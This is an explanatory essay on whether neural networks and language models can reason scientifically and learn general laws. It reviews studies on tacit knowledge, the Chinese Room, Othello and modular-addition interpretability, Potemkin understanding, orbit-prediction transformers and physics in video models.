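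Another of their examples suggests that the obstacle they describe may be a lack of information rather than a lack of reasoning. In the early days of a certain type of gas laser, many scientists built one from a circuit diagram and put a heavy component on the bench, where it seemed to belong. This made the connecting wire too long, and the laser did not work. Scientists who had spent time with a successful group mounted the component above the laser, which kept the wire short, often without knowing why that mattered. The scientists who had only the diagram were able to reason, but they didn't know where to mount the component.

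Collins and Thorne accept part of this reply. They think a model that handles speech could perhaps join a group of experts and pick up understanding as Collins did. But like Collins, it would still lack the long apprenticeship in physics that comes before specialising. Models may also be able to learn some unspoken knowledge without conversation. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) reports that models inferred know-how from records of experts' behaviour, and that this know-how helped novices more than the experts' own explanations did. Inferring such know-how is still less than learning the shared judgement of a closed research community.

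Collins and Thorne tested whether models reason about new problems by changing the Monty Hall puzzle so that the players are survivors of an apocalypse. In the original, a contestant picks one of three boxes, one of which holds a car and the others goats. The host opens another box to reveal a goat, then lets the contestant swap to the remaining box, which doubles the chance of winning the car. In April 2025, all 20 models advised the contestant in the new version to swap. All ten people whose answers Collins and Thorne counted considered that a goat might be worth more than a car after an apocalypse.

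The contrast is striking, but the question doesn't state what the contestant wants, and it is reasonable to assume that they want the car. Collins and Thorne also expected models to answer differently within a year or two, once people had discussed the puzzle in writing, so a later success on it would not count against them. But new puzzles could test their broader claim that models fail as soon as they meet a kind of question nobody has written about.

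Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, asked several models to write a paper about an invented discovery involving a neutron star ten times as massive as the Sun. Only one or two pointed out that neutron stars can't be much heavier than 2.5 Suns. The failure to check the claim is worrying, but missing conversations can't explain it because the limit is in textbooks. The researchers also requested a paper, not an assessment of the discovery.

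If the limit is lack of access, more compute will not remove it, because training longer on published text cannot supply a conversation that nobody recorded. Collins and Thorne's argument supports the conclusion that scaling alone is not enough, at least where knowledge is still taking shape. It gives much less reason to think that a neural network with the right access would fail. They expect machines to contribute in fields such as molecular biology, where researchers agree so fully on methods that much of the work is solving well-defined puzzles.

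### A checklist for judging the evidence

Scientific reasoning involves several abilities, and a person or machine can have some of them without the others. Wason's students easily thought of rules and worked out which numbers would fit them, but many chose poor experiments. The table lists six abilities and, for each, a result that would not be enough to demonstrate it.

| Ability | Example | What would not be enough |
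|---|---|---|
| Explain | Adams and Leverrier proposed an unseen planet to account for the path of Uranus. | Repeating an explanation found in the training text |
| Derive predictions | They calculated where the planet should be. | Restating the observations that prompted the hypothesis |
| Choose discriminating experiments | A student who is unsure between A and B tries 1-2-3. | Running many tests like 6-8-10, on which the hypotheses agree |
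| Revise | The student gives up A after a yes to 1-2-3. | Rewording A, or dropping a well-supported theory after one doubtful result |
| Generalise to new phenomena | Newton's law, developed for known bodies, also worked for a planet nobody had identified. | Succeeding on new cases that closely resemble the training data |
| Change the concepts | Einstein explained Mercury's orbit by treating gravity as the curvature of space and time. | Giving new names to existing concepts |

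## What understanding would add to correct answers

A machine could pass tests of all six abilities in the checklist and still face the objection that it doesn't understand the science. People who raise this objection may have any of three standards in mind, and each needs its own kind of evidence:

- Behavioural: the system gives right answers and keeps giving them in new cases. Tests from outside can show this.
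- Mechanistic: the system reaches its answers by a procedure that fits the problem. To show this, researchers have to look inside the system.
- Semantic: the symbols mean something to the system itself. Philosophers disagree about whether any test or inspection could show this.

The behavioural standard goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing, who proposed in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines can think with a test of whether one could pass for a person in conversation. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, agrees that what intelligence is matters less than whether people take a machine to be intelligent. That standard is too lenient for science, because a casual judge is easy to impress. Rapaport borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between friendly conversation and aggressive probing, and scientists would learn much more from the second. Turing compared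 his test to an oral exam, which examiners use to find out whether a student understands something or has learned it "parrot fashion".

Even a hard exam tests only the answers. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that would pass by looking up every reply in an enormous table of possible conversations, without working anything out. Nobody could build the whole table, but a real system may have stored the answers to the questions it is asked. It may also reach a right result by luck, as when an AI agent misdiagnoses a fault but repairs the system anyway. How a system reaches its answers matters to scientists because it determines what the system will do in untested cases.

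### The Chinese Room

The best-known argument for the semantic standard comes from the American philosopher John Searle, who published it in 1980. He imagined sitting in a locked room with a rulebook in English. People outside push in slips of paper with questions in Chinese, a language he doesn't know. The rulebook tells him which characters to send back, going only by their shapes, and it is so good that his answers read like those of a native speaker. The argument then runs as follows:

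1. Running a program means handling symbols by their form alone.
2. The man in the room does everything that a program for answering Chinese questions would do.
3. The man understands no Chinese.
4. So running such a program is not enough for understanding Chinese.

Searle accepted that machines can think, since he regarded the brain as a machine that does. He thought that understanding depends on the causal powers of the brain's biology, and that a computer simulation of a brain would not understand anything, just as a simulated rainstorm would not make anyone wet.

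According to the systems reply, the man is only part of a system that also includes the rulebook and slips, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system and would still understand no Chinese. Defenders of the reply can say that a computer often runs one program inside another, and that the two may have different abilities. The man might therefore truthfully say in English that he understands no Chinese, even if the program he is running does. Searle found it absurd that a person who follows rules could contain a second mind. But step 3 is about the man and step 4 is about the program, so the argument needs a further reason to get from one to the other.

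Defenders of the robot reply accept that shuffling symbols is not enough and propose connecting the program to the world. If a robot had cameras and arms, its symbol for "hamburger" would have a causal link to hamburgers. Searle answered that the camera's signals would reach the man as more slips of paper. He would not know that they came from a camera, so he would learn nothing about hamburgers from them. This answer again relies on what the man knows. Someone who thinks that symbols get their meaning from causal links will say that the links exist whether or not he knows about them.

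If Searle is right, more compute cannot produce understanding. It would only let a program follow more rules or follow them faster. A language model contains no rulebook for Chinese, but the man could do its arithmetic by hand and still not understand Chinese. GPT-3 needs roughly one multiplication per weight for each token, so at one multiplication a second he would take about 5,500 years to produce a single token. But Searle's argument applies equally to reinforcement learning, the new algorithms that Levine hopes for, and any other program, so it is not an objection to scaling in particular.

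Searle's Chinese room argument does not limit what a program can do, because it assumes that the room's answers are as good as a Chinese speaker's. Suppose the slips passed into the room gave the observed path of Uranus, and the man inside sent back characters giving Neptune's position. Astronomers could use them to find Neptune, whatever the man understood. A critic could still define scientific reasoning so that it requires semantic understanding. That would protect the conclusion that a program cannot reason scientifically, but the conclusion would no longer predict that a machine will fail at any part of science.

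### Understanding as a skill

The philosopher of science Henk de Regt offers an account of understanding that is demanding but easier to test. In *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017), he argues that scientists understand a phenomenon when they can explain it with a theory that is intelligible to them. A theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculations.

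His main example is the kinetic theory of gases, which treats a gas as a large number of molecules moving around and striking the walls of their container. Someone who understands the theory can see without an equation that heating a sealed container raises the pressure, because faster molecules hit the walls harder and more often. A person could have memorised this from a textbook, so a good test would change the situation. If every molecule stuck to the wall it hit, heating the gas would raise the pressure briefly but make it fall sooner, because faster molecules reach the walls earlier.

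This criterion does not clearly exclude a machine. A neural network only calculates, but de Regt's condition concerns the theory's equations, and a network could recognise which way the pressure will go without solving them. Scientists need this skill to decide which effects they can ignore and how to model a new situation. A program can solve the equations it is given without this skill, which is one reason accurate predictions alone are not enough. Someone who holds the semantic standard could reply that a machine with this skill only behaves as if the theory were intelligible to it. That may be so, but the machine would still have the ability that makes understanding valuable to scientists.

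### A game board inside a network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how a network computes its answers by studying its weights and activations. Drawing on such work, Beckmann and Queloz argue in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) that language models can grasp concepts, the state of the world, and general principles. For concepts, they point to a pattern of activation in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When Anthropic's researchers raised this pattern to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge.

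The classic example for the state of the world is a 2023 experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues with the board game Othello. Two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps the opponent's discs in a straight line, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc may change colour many times, so the list of moves doesn't directly show what is on the board. Li and colleagues trained a small language model only on lists of moves, to predict the next move. It learned to give legal moves almost every time, even in games that began with an opening they had kept out of training. That opening accounts for a quarter of all possible games.

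The researchers trained probes to find out whether the network kept track of the board. A probe is a separate, smaller model trained to predict some fact, such as the colour of a square, from the network's activations. Linear probes failed. More complex ones succeeded, with an error rate as low as 1.7%, but a complex probe might be working out the position instead of reading it from the network. Neel Nanda and colleagues then found that linear probes worked almost perfectly when they were trained to label squares "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. A linear probe only computes a weighted sum of the activations, so it has little capacity to work out the position on its own.

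Both groups also changed the activations mid-game, for example so that a black disc registered as white. The network then made moves that were legal on the altered board but illegal on the real one. This is much stronger evidence than a successful probe, because it shows that the network's moves depend on this information.

Beckmann and Queloz report that later researchers found similar board representations in larger models, but also that the network uses cruder methods. It relied less on its representation of the board towards the end of a game, when few moves remained and shortcuts worked nearly as well. Other researchers found rules that applied only in particular places on the board, such as one for moves to square A4 when certain neighbours were occupied. Othello is also a small, closed game in which nothing is hidden or left to chance. Tracking the state of such a game is a lesser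 achievement than finding a law, so researchers have asked similar questions about networks trained on planetary orbits.

### From memorising to calculating

Nanda and colleagues (2023) found a clearer case of a general principle in a network that learned modular addition, where numbers wrap around as on a clock, so 9 + 5 gives 2. They used 113 numbers instead of 12, so 55 + 71 gives 126 − 113 = 13. They trained a one-layer transformer on some of the possible sums and tested it on the rest.

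The network soon got every training example right but nearly every new one wrong, as it would if it had memorised the table. After about 10,000 passes through the training examples, its accuracy on new sums rose sharply to almost 100%. Researchers call this shift grokking, and one of them discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before going on vacation.

When Nanda and colleagues examined the weights, they found that the network was using trigonometry. It converted each number into an angle: for a frequency *k*, the number *a* became A = 2π*ka*/113, and *b* became B in the same way. It then combined the two angles using standard formulas:

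- cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B
- sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

Adding angles handles the wrapping around, since a full turn returns to the starting point. Finally, the network scored every possible answer *c* by cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113). For 55 + 71, the answer 13 leaves 113 in the brackets, which gives a whole number of turns and the highest possible score, 1. At a frequency of 1, however, the wrong answer 14 scores 0.998, which is hard to tell from 1. At a frequency of 30, it scores only −0.10. The network added the scores from five frequencies, so that only the right answer scored high at all five.

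The researchers then disabled the trigonometric part, and separately everything else, at different points in training. This showed that the procedure had formed gradually while the test results were still poor. Accuracy jumped only later, as the network lost what it had memorised. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights that favours compact solutions, drove this loss. Without weight decay or a similar pressure, the networks did not grok.

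This result counts against premise 4, that more compute improves the fit without changing its kind. With the same network, data and training method, longer training turned a memorised table into a procedure that worked for sums the network had never seen. Unlike the one-weight network, which had a single example, this network had examples covering the whole circle, and weight decay supplied an inductive bias, a tendency to adopt one kind of rule when the data allow several. But the new sums came from the same table as the old ones, and the task had an exact, compact rule. The experiment shows that the change can happen, but not how often it happens when the data are messy and nobody knows the rule.

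### Mixed procedures in larger models

Large language models use a mixture of good and bad procedures, which Beckmann and Queloz call a "motley mix". When one of Anthropic's models added 36 and 59, some parts estimated that the sum was near 92 while others computed its last digit, and together they gave 95. In tests of logic, researchers found a part that correctly tracked an argument's form, but parts that responded to its content could override it. The models were therefore less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises sounded absurd. People make the same mistake, but Beckmann and Queloz think people are better than the models at overriding their shortcuts and looking for a few principles that explain many facts.

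Beckmann and Queloz also distinguish principles that a model learns in training from principles that it finds while working on a new problem, which is closer to what scientists do. The ARC puzzles, on which o3 did much better than earlier models, test whether a model can do this. But Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes research by Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute in which reasoning models solved carefully designed visual puzzles using "surface-level 'shortcuts'".

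Reasoning models write out their steps, but experiments reported by Quanta Magazine show that these steps are poor evidence of a sound procedure. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University replaced the correct steps with wrong or irrelevant ones, and the model did no worse on a formal reasoning task. In another experiment, strings of dots worked in place of written steps. A third group found that 30% to 60% of the steps in some open models had almost no effect on the answer. Most of this work used smaller models, and the models may still have a sound procedure. To find out, researchers have to examine the models' internal workings, but the developers of the leading models keep the weights secret.

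### Defining a concept and misapplying it

Behaviour can also be evidence against understanding. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) report that GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme. When asked to write in that scheme, it produced lines that did not rhyme, and it then recognised that they did not. The researchers call this Potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend.

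They argue that an exam can test people's understanding of a concept with only a few questions because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, and a good exam catches all of them. For example, someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. If language models misunderstand concepts in other ways, they can pass the exam without understanding the concept.

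Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still failed 40% of the time when producing an example of it and 40% when editing one. They were wrong about 28% of the time when judging whether something was an example. The researchers reported this last rate as 55% because they doubled it so that 100% would mean guessing. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, halves all three rates, which makes the failures in producing and editing look half as common as they were.

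The post's other objections are better. Mancoridis and colleagues did not test a human control group, and they assumed that people who can define a concept can use it. Many students memorise definitions they cannot apply. The formal definition is also strict, since one wrong answer shows that a model lacks the concept. By that standard, a poet who miscounted syllables once would not understand haikus.

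The researchers also had models check their own work. GPT-4o disagreed with its own classification of an example about 32% of the time, and the reasoning model o3-mini less than 2%. But when models wrote related questions, answered them and graded the answers, o3-mini's grades were wrong or inconsistent in about 33% of cases and GPT-4o's in 23%. This second test partly measures poor grading. In one case, Claude correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, and then rejected its own answer.

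Later work suggests that poor grading is a separate weakness. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers inserted an obvious flaw into mathematical solutions but left the final answer correct. Reasoning models that are good at producing such solutions could be very bad at noticing the flaw. When the researchers altered a model's internal representation of the final answer, its verdict on the reasoning often flipped. The verdicts therefore depended partly on whether the conclusion was right, which in science would mean accepting bad evidence for theories that happen to be true.

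The gap between knowing and applying also varies greatly with the test. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026), a Llama model recognised what characters in short stories knew or believed 99.4% of the time, but was right only 27.5% of the time when it had to predict or judge their behaviour. On a second set of stories, the gap was at most 8.5 percentage points for every model, and on a third, one model did better at applying than at recognising. The researchers closed part of the gap without retraining the models. Where that works, the model had the knowledge but failed to use it, which is less serious than lacking the concept.

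### What would count as defeat

If a language model solves a hard problem, critics can say it retrieved the solution from its training data, and if it fails at an easy one, defenders can say the next model will do better. The mathematician Elchanan Mossel (2026) argues in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* that claims of reasoning by language models therefore don't meet Popper's requirement that a scientific claim be open to refutation.

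Mossel gives several reasons. Outsiders cannot search the training data for an earlier version of a supposed discovery. Companies keep updating their models, so even the original team may not be able to repeat an experiment. Researchers seldom publish their full conversations with the model, which would show how much of the idea was their own. They also rarely report failed attempts, or what they could have achieved in the same time without AI. Mossel wants anyone who credits a model with a discovery to publish the training code, the training data in searchable form, the model itself and the full transcript. None of the major commercial developers publishes its training data, though IBM does for its Granite models.

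OpenAI's May 2026 proof of a result on the unit distance problem illustrates the difficulty. The company released a summary that two human experts had rewritten with the help of another model, but Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that it had released the model's chain of thought and that anyone could look at it.

Mossel directs his argument at people who say that models reason, but secrecy about training data makes their opponents' claim at least as hard to refute. Finding the same proof in an older paper would be strong evidence against the claim that a model discovered it. To refute the claim that the model retrieved the proof, and so confirm a discovery, someone would have to search all the training data and find nothing, and a determined critic could still suspect a version in another language or notation.

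Some participants in this debate have made testable claims. Kambhampati's working hypothesis is that reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval", something between matching patterns and reasoning. He expects them to fail on problems that need more steps than their training prepared them for. If a model with known training reliably solved much longer problems of the same kind, without outside software to check its work, he would have to give up at least that part of the hypothesis. Researchers at Apple reported a failure of this type in 2025. Bubeck says it came from a quirk of training and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. Repeating Apple's tests on those models would show whether he is right.

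Mossel suggests comparing how well models answer questions about older and newer knowledge, since a model that only retrieves should do worse on results that came after its training. Newer results may also be harder, so the two sets of questions would need to match in difficulty. Both sides would also have to say beforehand how large a drop would count against their view. The result would not matter to someone who holds Searle's semantic standard, because Searle already assumes that the machine answers every question correctly.

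## Whether networks that predict well learn general laws

Levine illustrates premise 2 with the motion of the planets. In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler used Tycho Brahe's measurements to find three laws that describe the shape, speed and period of planetary orbits. These laws also work for moons and artificial satellites, but not for a falling apple. Isaac Newton's theory covers both orbits and falling objects. Levine expects that a neural network trained on Brahe's records would not find even Kepler's laws. It could predict where the known planets will appear from Earth, but not how other bodies or other planetary systems move, and it could not improve by asking why planets move as they do.

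Accurate predictions would not prove her wrong, because astronomers made them long before they had a law. MIT Physics' *Big Data Doesn't Interpret Itself* describes how Babylonian astronomers recorded the sky for centuries, found cycles that had repeated many times and assumed they would continue. Ptolemy's followers predicted the planets for a thousand years by stacking circles on circles. According to The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding*, predictions barely improved when Newton's theory replaced this system. But Newton's theory explained every orbit with one law, which also explained falling apples and the tides.

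### A network trained on simulated orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tried a much larger version of Levine's example. They simulated ten million solar systems, each with a sun and up to ten planets, and trained a transformer to predict each planet's next position. The network had 109 million weights, similar in size to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model.

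The researchers turned positions into tokens so they could train the network the same way as a language model. They divided each of the map's two axes into 7,000 bins and gave every bin its own token. The training set contained 20 billion tokens.

The network predicted planets' positions very well, even in solar systems that were not in its training data. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in positions (R² above 0.9999). When it predicted one step ahead, its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating the planet's last position.

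This counts against part of Levine's forecast, since the network also predicted well for planetary systems it hadn't trained on. But the network she imagined had records of only one system, while this one trained on ten million. The new systems also came from the same simulator, with masses and distances in the same ranges, so they were not out-of-distribution.

### The inductive bias probe

Vafa and colleagues tested whether the network had also acquired a world model, an internal representation of a system's states and the rules for how they change. In Newtonian mechanics, the state consists of the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which together determine what happens next. They reasoned that a network with such a model would rely on the state when it learned something new from a few examples. They call their test for this reliance an inductive bias probe.

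A simpler case from the same paper shows how the probe works. Someone walks along a row of five squares, starting on square 1, and each token is a step right, a step left or a pause. The sequences "right" and "right, right, left" both end on square 2. The researchers train a network to predict the next token, then randomly label each square 0 or 1. They fine-tune the network by training it further on 100 sequences, each given the label of the square it ends on. They then check how the network labels other sequences, and repeat this with new random labels.

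A network that keeps track of the walker's position should give the same label to sequences that end on the same square. It should not keep giving the same label to sequences that end on different squares. If *m*(*x*) is the label that the fine-tuned network gives to sequence *x*, the two scores are:

- respecting state = the probability that *m*(*x*) = *m*(*y*) when *x* and *y* end in the same state
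- distinguishing state = 1 − the probability that *m*(*x*) = *m*(*y*) when *x* and *y* end in different states

Both scores are averages over the random datasets, rescaled so that 0 means the network is uninformative and 1 is perfect. The second is necessary because a network that labelled everything 0 would score perfectly on the first. The transformer always predicted legal steps on the five squares but scored only 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it. The LSTM, an older kind of network, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

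Planets need a more general version, because their states vary continuously. For two orbits *x* and *y*, the researchers calculate how well the network's output for one predicts its output for the other:

*I*(*x*, *y*) = −(the average of [*m*(*x*) − *m*(*y*)]² over the fine-tuning datasets)

They then do the same for an "oracle", a model that receives the true state directly. The network's inductive bias towards Newtonian mechanics is its average *I* over pairs of orbits for which the oracle's *I* has a given value. If the network extrapolates as the oracle does, its average matches the oracle's value across the whole range.

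Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network separately on each of 100 small datasets, in which every output was a simple function of the Newtonian state. The network often gave similar outputs for orbits in very different states and different outputs for orbits in nearly the same state.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the network because the oracle had the planet's mass. A planet's mass hardly affects its own path around a much heavier sun, so nobody could work it out from the positions. Vafa and colleagues addressed much of this problem in a second version. They trained a new network on pairs of bodies with masses in the same range and gave it two correct outputs from each trajectory before asking for the rest, but it still did badly.

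### Meaningless laws of gravity

The researchers also tested the network on force, the central quantity in Newton's theory. They fine-tuned it on the true gravitational forces at 1% of the points on the orbits of our solar system, and it predicted the forces at the other points poorly. They then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems and fed its predictions into symbolic regression, a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers.

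Newton's law says that the force is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses and *r* is the distance between them. The program never found this formula. It returned a different one for each of five samples of the network's predictions, including:

- cos(cos(2.19*m*₁))
- cos(sin(0.48/*m*₁))
- sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁)

Three of the five formulas left out distance. The search could find the right formula, because it recovered Newton's law from all five samples when the predictions came from a simple method that had access to the true state.

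Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it used a different law for each sample. The formulas are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because all five samples came from one fine-tuned network, and a program that has to fit a formula to bad predictions will probably return a strange one that differs each time. The result does show that the network had not learned a general law of force, even after training on thousands of examples.

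The same probe gave a more mixed result for the board game Othello. Networks trained on lists of moves tended to treat two different boards alike if both allowed the same next moves. They had been trained only to predict legal moves, which does not require knowing the whole board. Still, this training helped with a new task. When the researchers fine-tuned a transformer to tell which colour had more discs, it was right 95.6% of the time if it had first learned to predict moves and 75.4% if it had not. These results fit the evidence that Othello networks represent the board internally, but also suggest that they do not fully rely on that representation when they learn something new.

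### Why the predictions did not need Newton

A planet alone with its sun follows the same ellipse forever. Anyone who has enough earlier positions can therefore work out the ellipse and continue along it, which is roughly Kepler's approach. Newton's approach is to calculate the sun's pull at the current position. For a short time step Δ*t*:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + Δ*t*² × acceleration

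The acceleration points towards the sun and has size *GM*/*r*², where *M* is the sun's mass and *G* is the gravitational constant. This example uses units in which *GM* = 1, a circular orbit of radius 1 and a time step of 0.2. The planet was at (0.980, −0.199) one step ago and is now at (1, 0), so its acceleration is (−1, 0). The formula gives (2 − 0.980 − 0.04, 0.199) = (0.980, 0.199), which matches the planet's next position on the circle to three decimal places.

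The two approaches agree for every planet subject only to its sun's pull, and Vafa and colleagues' simulation contained no other kind. They left out the pull of the planets on one another because it is small. In the real solar system, that pull made Uranus stray from its calculated path and led Adams and Leverrier to Neptune. The simulated orbits used to train the network included no such deviations, and the training data included no falling objects. More orbits of the same kind would not have distinguished the two approaches, just as more tests of 6-8-10 in Wason's puzzle would not distinguish two hypotheses that both predict a yes.

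So no amount of this data could favour Newton's laws over Kepler's. The rule the network learned had to depend on its inductive bias, which comes from its design and training.

### Three missing assumptions

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues at Stanford University (2026) identified three assumptions about the physical world that are missing from the design of an ordinary transformer.

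The first is spatial smoothness, the idea that nearby points are related. Dividing the map into 7,000 bins per axis had removed this information. Each bin's token starts out as a random list of 768 numbers, so the tokens for neighbouring bins are initially no more alike than those for bins at opposite ends of the map. The network has to learn from the data which bins are close together.

Liu and colleagues examined the network that Vafa's group had trained and found that it had only partly learned a map of space. When they used a linear probe to read each bin's position from its token, they got an R² of about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds of points. Without a good map, the network could not reliably work out the distance between a planet and its sun, let alone a force that depends on that distance.

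To find out how the map forms, they trained small transformers on an easier problem, a point moving back and forth along a line. With *D* training tokens and *V* bins, the error in the map closely followed this formula:

1 − *R*² ≈ 0.52 × *D*^−1.15 × *V*^1.33

With 128 bins and 40,000 tokens, for example, the error is 0.0017. Doubling the number of bins multiplies the error by 2^1.33, or about 2.5, to 0.0042. Bringing it back to 0.0017 requires 2^(1.33/1.15), or about 2.2, times as much data, which is roughly 89,000 tokens. Finer bins therefore give more exact positions, but each time the number of bins doubles, the network needs more than twice as much data to keep the error the same.

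Liu and colleagues found that the formula, which implies that enough data would solve the problem, broke down at larger scales even for motion along a line. When they increased the data to 100 million tokens with 7,000 bins, the map kept improving, but the gains slowed markedly. Giving each token 768 numbers instead of 32 helped little and may have made things worse, while reducing the number of bins to 128 made the map dramatically better. For the planetary experiment, which used 7,000 bins and 20 billion tokens, the formula gives an error of about one in ten million, but the measured error was 0.14. The formula was never a forecast for orbits, however, which are more complicated than motion along a line.

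Another solution is to drop the bins and give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that it worked less well. Liu and colleagues traced the weaker results to a second missing assumption, stability. A network generates an orbit by basing each new prediction on its earlier ones, so small errors build up. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the planet often fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. They fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to predict from slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, networks that used plain coordinates predicted better than those that used bins, at every size of training set.

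The network still did not learn Newton's approach. For that, Liu and colleagues had to add a third assumption, temporal locality, which means that the future depends only on the immediate past. Newton's formula needs just the current and previous positions, while a transformer normally looks back over a long history. The researchers varied how many past positions the network could use, and applied linear probes to its activations:

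| Past positions available | R² for the features of the ellipse | R² for the force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

The network represented the length, width and direction of the ellipse when it was given a long history of positions, and the force when it was given only two. Levine's forecast that a network would not reach Kepler's level is therefore too pessimistic, at least for a network with smooth inputs and some noise in training.

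The claim about Newton needs two qualifications. Every sun in this experiment had the same mass, whereas the masses in Vafa and colleagues' simulation varied tenfold. Two positions are not enough to work out an unknown mass, so the network would have needed at least a third there. Also, a linear probe can calculate acceleration from three successive positions using only addition and subtraction, by rearranging Newton's formula, so it might find "force" in a network that only stores those positions accurately. The difference between the two rows of the table suggests that the network does more than store positions, but a better test would be to change the force inside the network and see whether the planet's next position changes accordingly, as researchers did with the discs in Othello.

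Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their network does not produce an equation, and that they found the force only because they knew to look for it. They also knew in advance that Newton's formula uses two positions. A scientist studying an unknown phenomenon could try several lengths of history and keep the one that predicts best, but here that would have been the wrong choice. The networks with a long history learned Kepler's ellipses rather than Newton's force, yet they predicted more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. This is a problem for Sutskever's argument that predicting well enough means understanding what produced the data.

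### Simple physics in video models

Orbits are an unusual case because two rules fit them equally well. *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) tested whether video models could learn simpler laws from videos. It used diffusion models, which produce a video by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. The researchers trained them from scratch on simulated videos of flat shapes, so that nothing learned elsewhere could affect the result.

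In the simplest videos, a ball moves across the screen at constant speed, as the law of inertia requires. Kang and colleagues gave the model the first three frames, enough to work out the speed, and had it generate the rest. They also used videos of colliding balls and of a ball falling in a curve. They increased the number of training videos from 30,000 to three million, and the size of the model from 22 million to 310 million weights. For recombined cases, they used separate videos in which a red ball and four of eight kinds of object, such as balls, bars and jars, fall and hit one another. They kept ten of the 70 possible combinations for testing.

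| Test | What was new | Effect of more data or a larger model |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | Speeds and sizes not used in training but within the same range | The error in the ball's speed fell from 0.022 to 0.012, close to the 0.010 that came from the measuring method itself |
| Recombined | Familiar objects in a new combination | The share of videos that people judged physically implausible fell from 67% to 10% |
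| Out-of-distribution | Speeds or sizes outside the training range | The error showed no steady improvement and was still 0.427 for the model that reached 0.012 in the first test |

Scaling improved results on the recombined cases. The share of implausible videos fell from 67% to 10% when the researchers raised the number of combinations in training from six to 60 and the number of videos from 600,000 to six million. Because both rose together, their separate effects can't be determined from these figures, but Kang and colleagues think that variety matters more than the number of videos. Model size also helped, as a model about a fifth as large, trained on the same 60 combinations, produced 24% implausible videos.

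On cases outside the training distribution, neither more training data nor a larger model made a consistent difference to the error. For a mid-sized model, the error was 0.433 with 30,000 videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with three million. The law of inertia is very simple, and a model that had learned it would have kept a slow ball moving slowly.

In a further experiment, Kang and colleagues trained a model only on videos of very slow and very fast balls. Given a ball of medium speed, it tended to speed the ball up or slow it down until the motion resembled the training videos. When they narrowed the gap between the slow and fast speeds, the model handled most of the speeds in between. The models were thus fairly good at handling cases that fell between familiar ones, but bad at handling cases outside that range.

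In another experiment, the training videos showed fast balls moving in both directions. A slow ball that started out moving right would sometimes reverse direction, apparently because a leftward video was the closest match. Colour counted most in determining which training example was closest, followed by size, speed and shape. In all 1,400 tests, a model that had seen only red balls and blue squares turned blue balls into squares and red squares into balls.

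These results support premise 2 more directly than the planetary experiment does. The law was simple and the training videos followed it exactly, yet the models still imitated the nearest example. However, the recombined scenes show that "where the training data reach" can extend well beyond the examples. A model that has learned how bars fall and how balls bounce may be able to handle a scene with both, even if the two never appeared together in its training videos.

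### Larger and newer video models

Kang and colleagues' models were small, and researchers have since tested larger ones. In *YoCausal*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 13 openly available video models with up to 14 billion weights, measuring how improbable each model rated real videos played backwards. They compared videos that show a clear cause and effect, such as a hammer breaking a vase, with videos that do not, such as a car driving along a highway. A model with some grasp of cause and effect should rate reversed videos as more improbable in the first group. Larger models tended to perform better overall (a rank correlation of 0.66), but people outperformed all of them.

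This is some evidence that scaling helps, but the 13 models also differ in design and training data. Recognizing that a reversed video is unusual also requires much less than knowing a general law. *YoCausal* did not test whether larger models extrapolate to speeds absent from their training data.

In *Apple-π* (2026), video models were generally worse at scenes that involve several physical laws in turn than at scenes that involve only one. They had trouble using the position and speed an object reached under one law as the starting point for the next. They also did worse on real footage than on simulations, although the laws were the same.

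A model's videos may not reveal everything it has learned. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports that the internal activations of video models clearly indicate whether a video is physically plausible, even when the videos they generate break the same laws. The models may therefore fail partly because they don't use information they have already learned. But the activations only distinguish plausible videos from implausible ones, which a model could do without having learned a general law.

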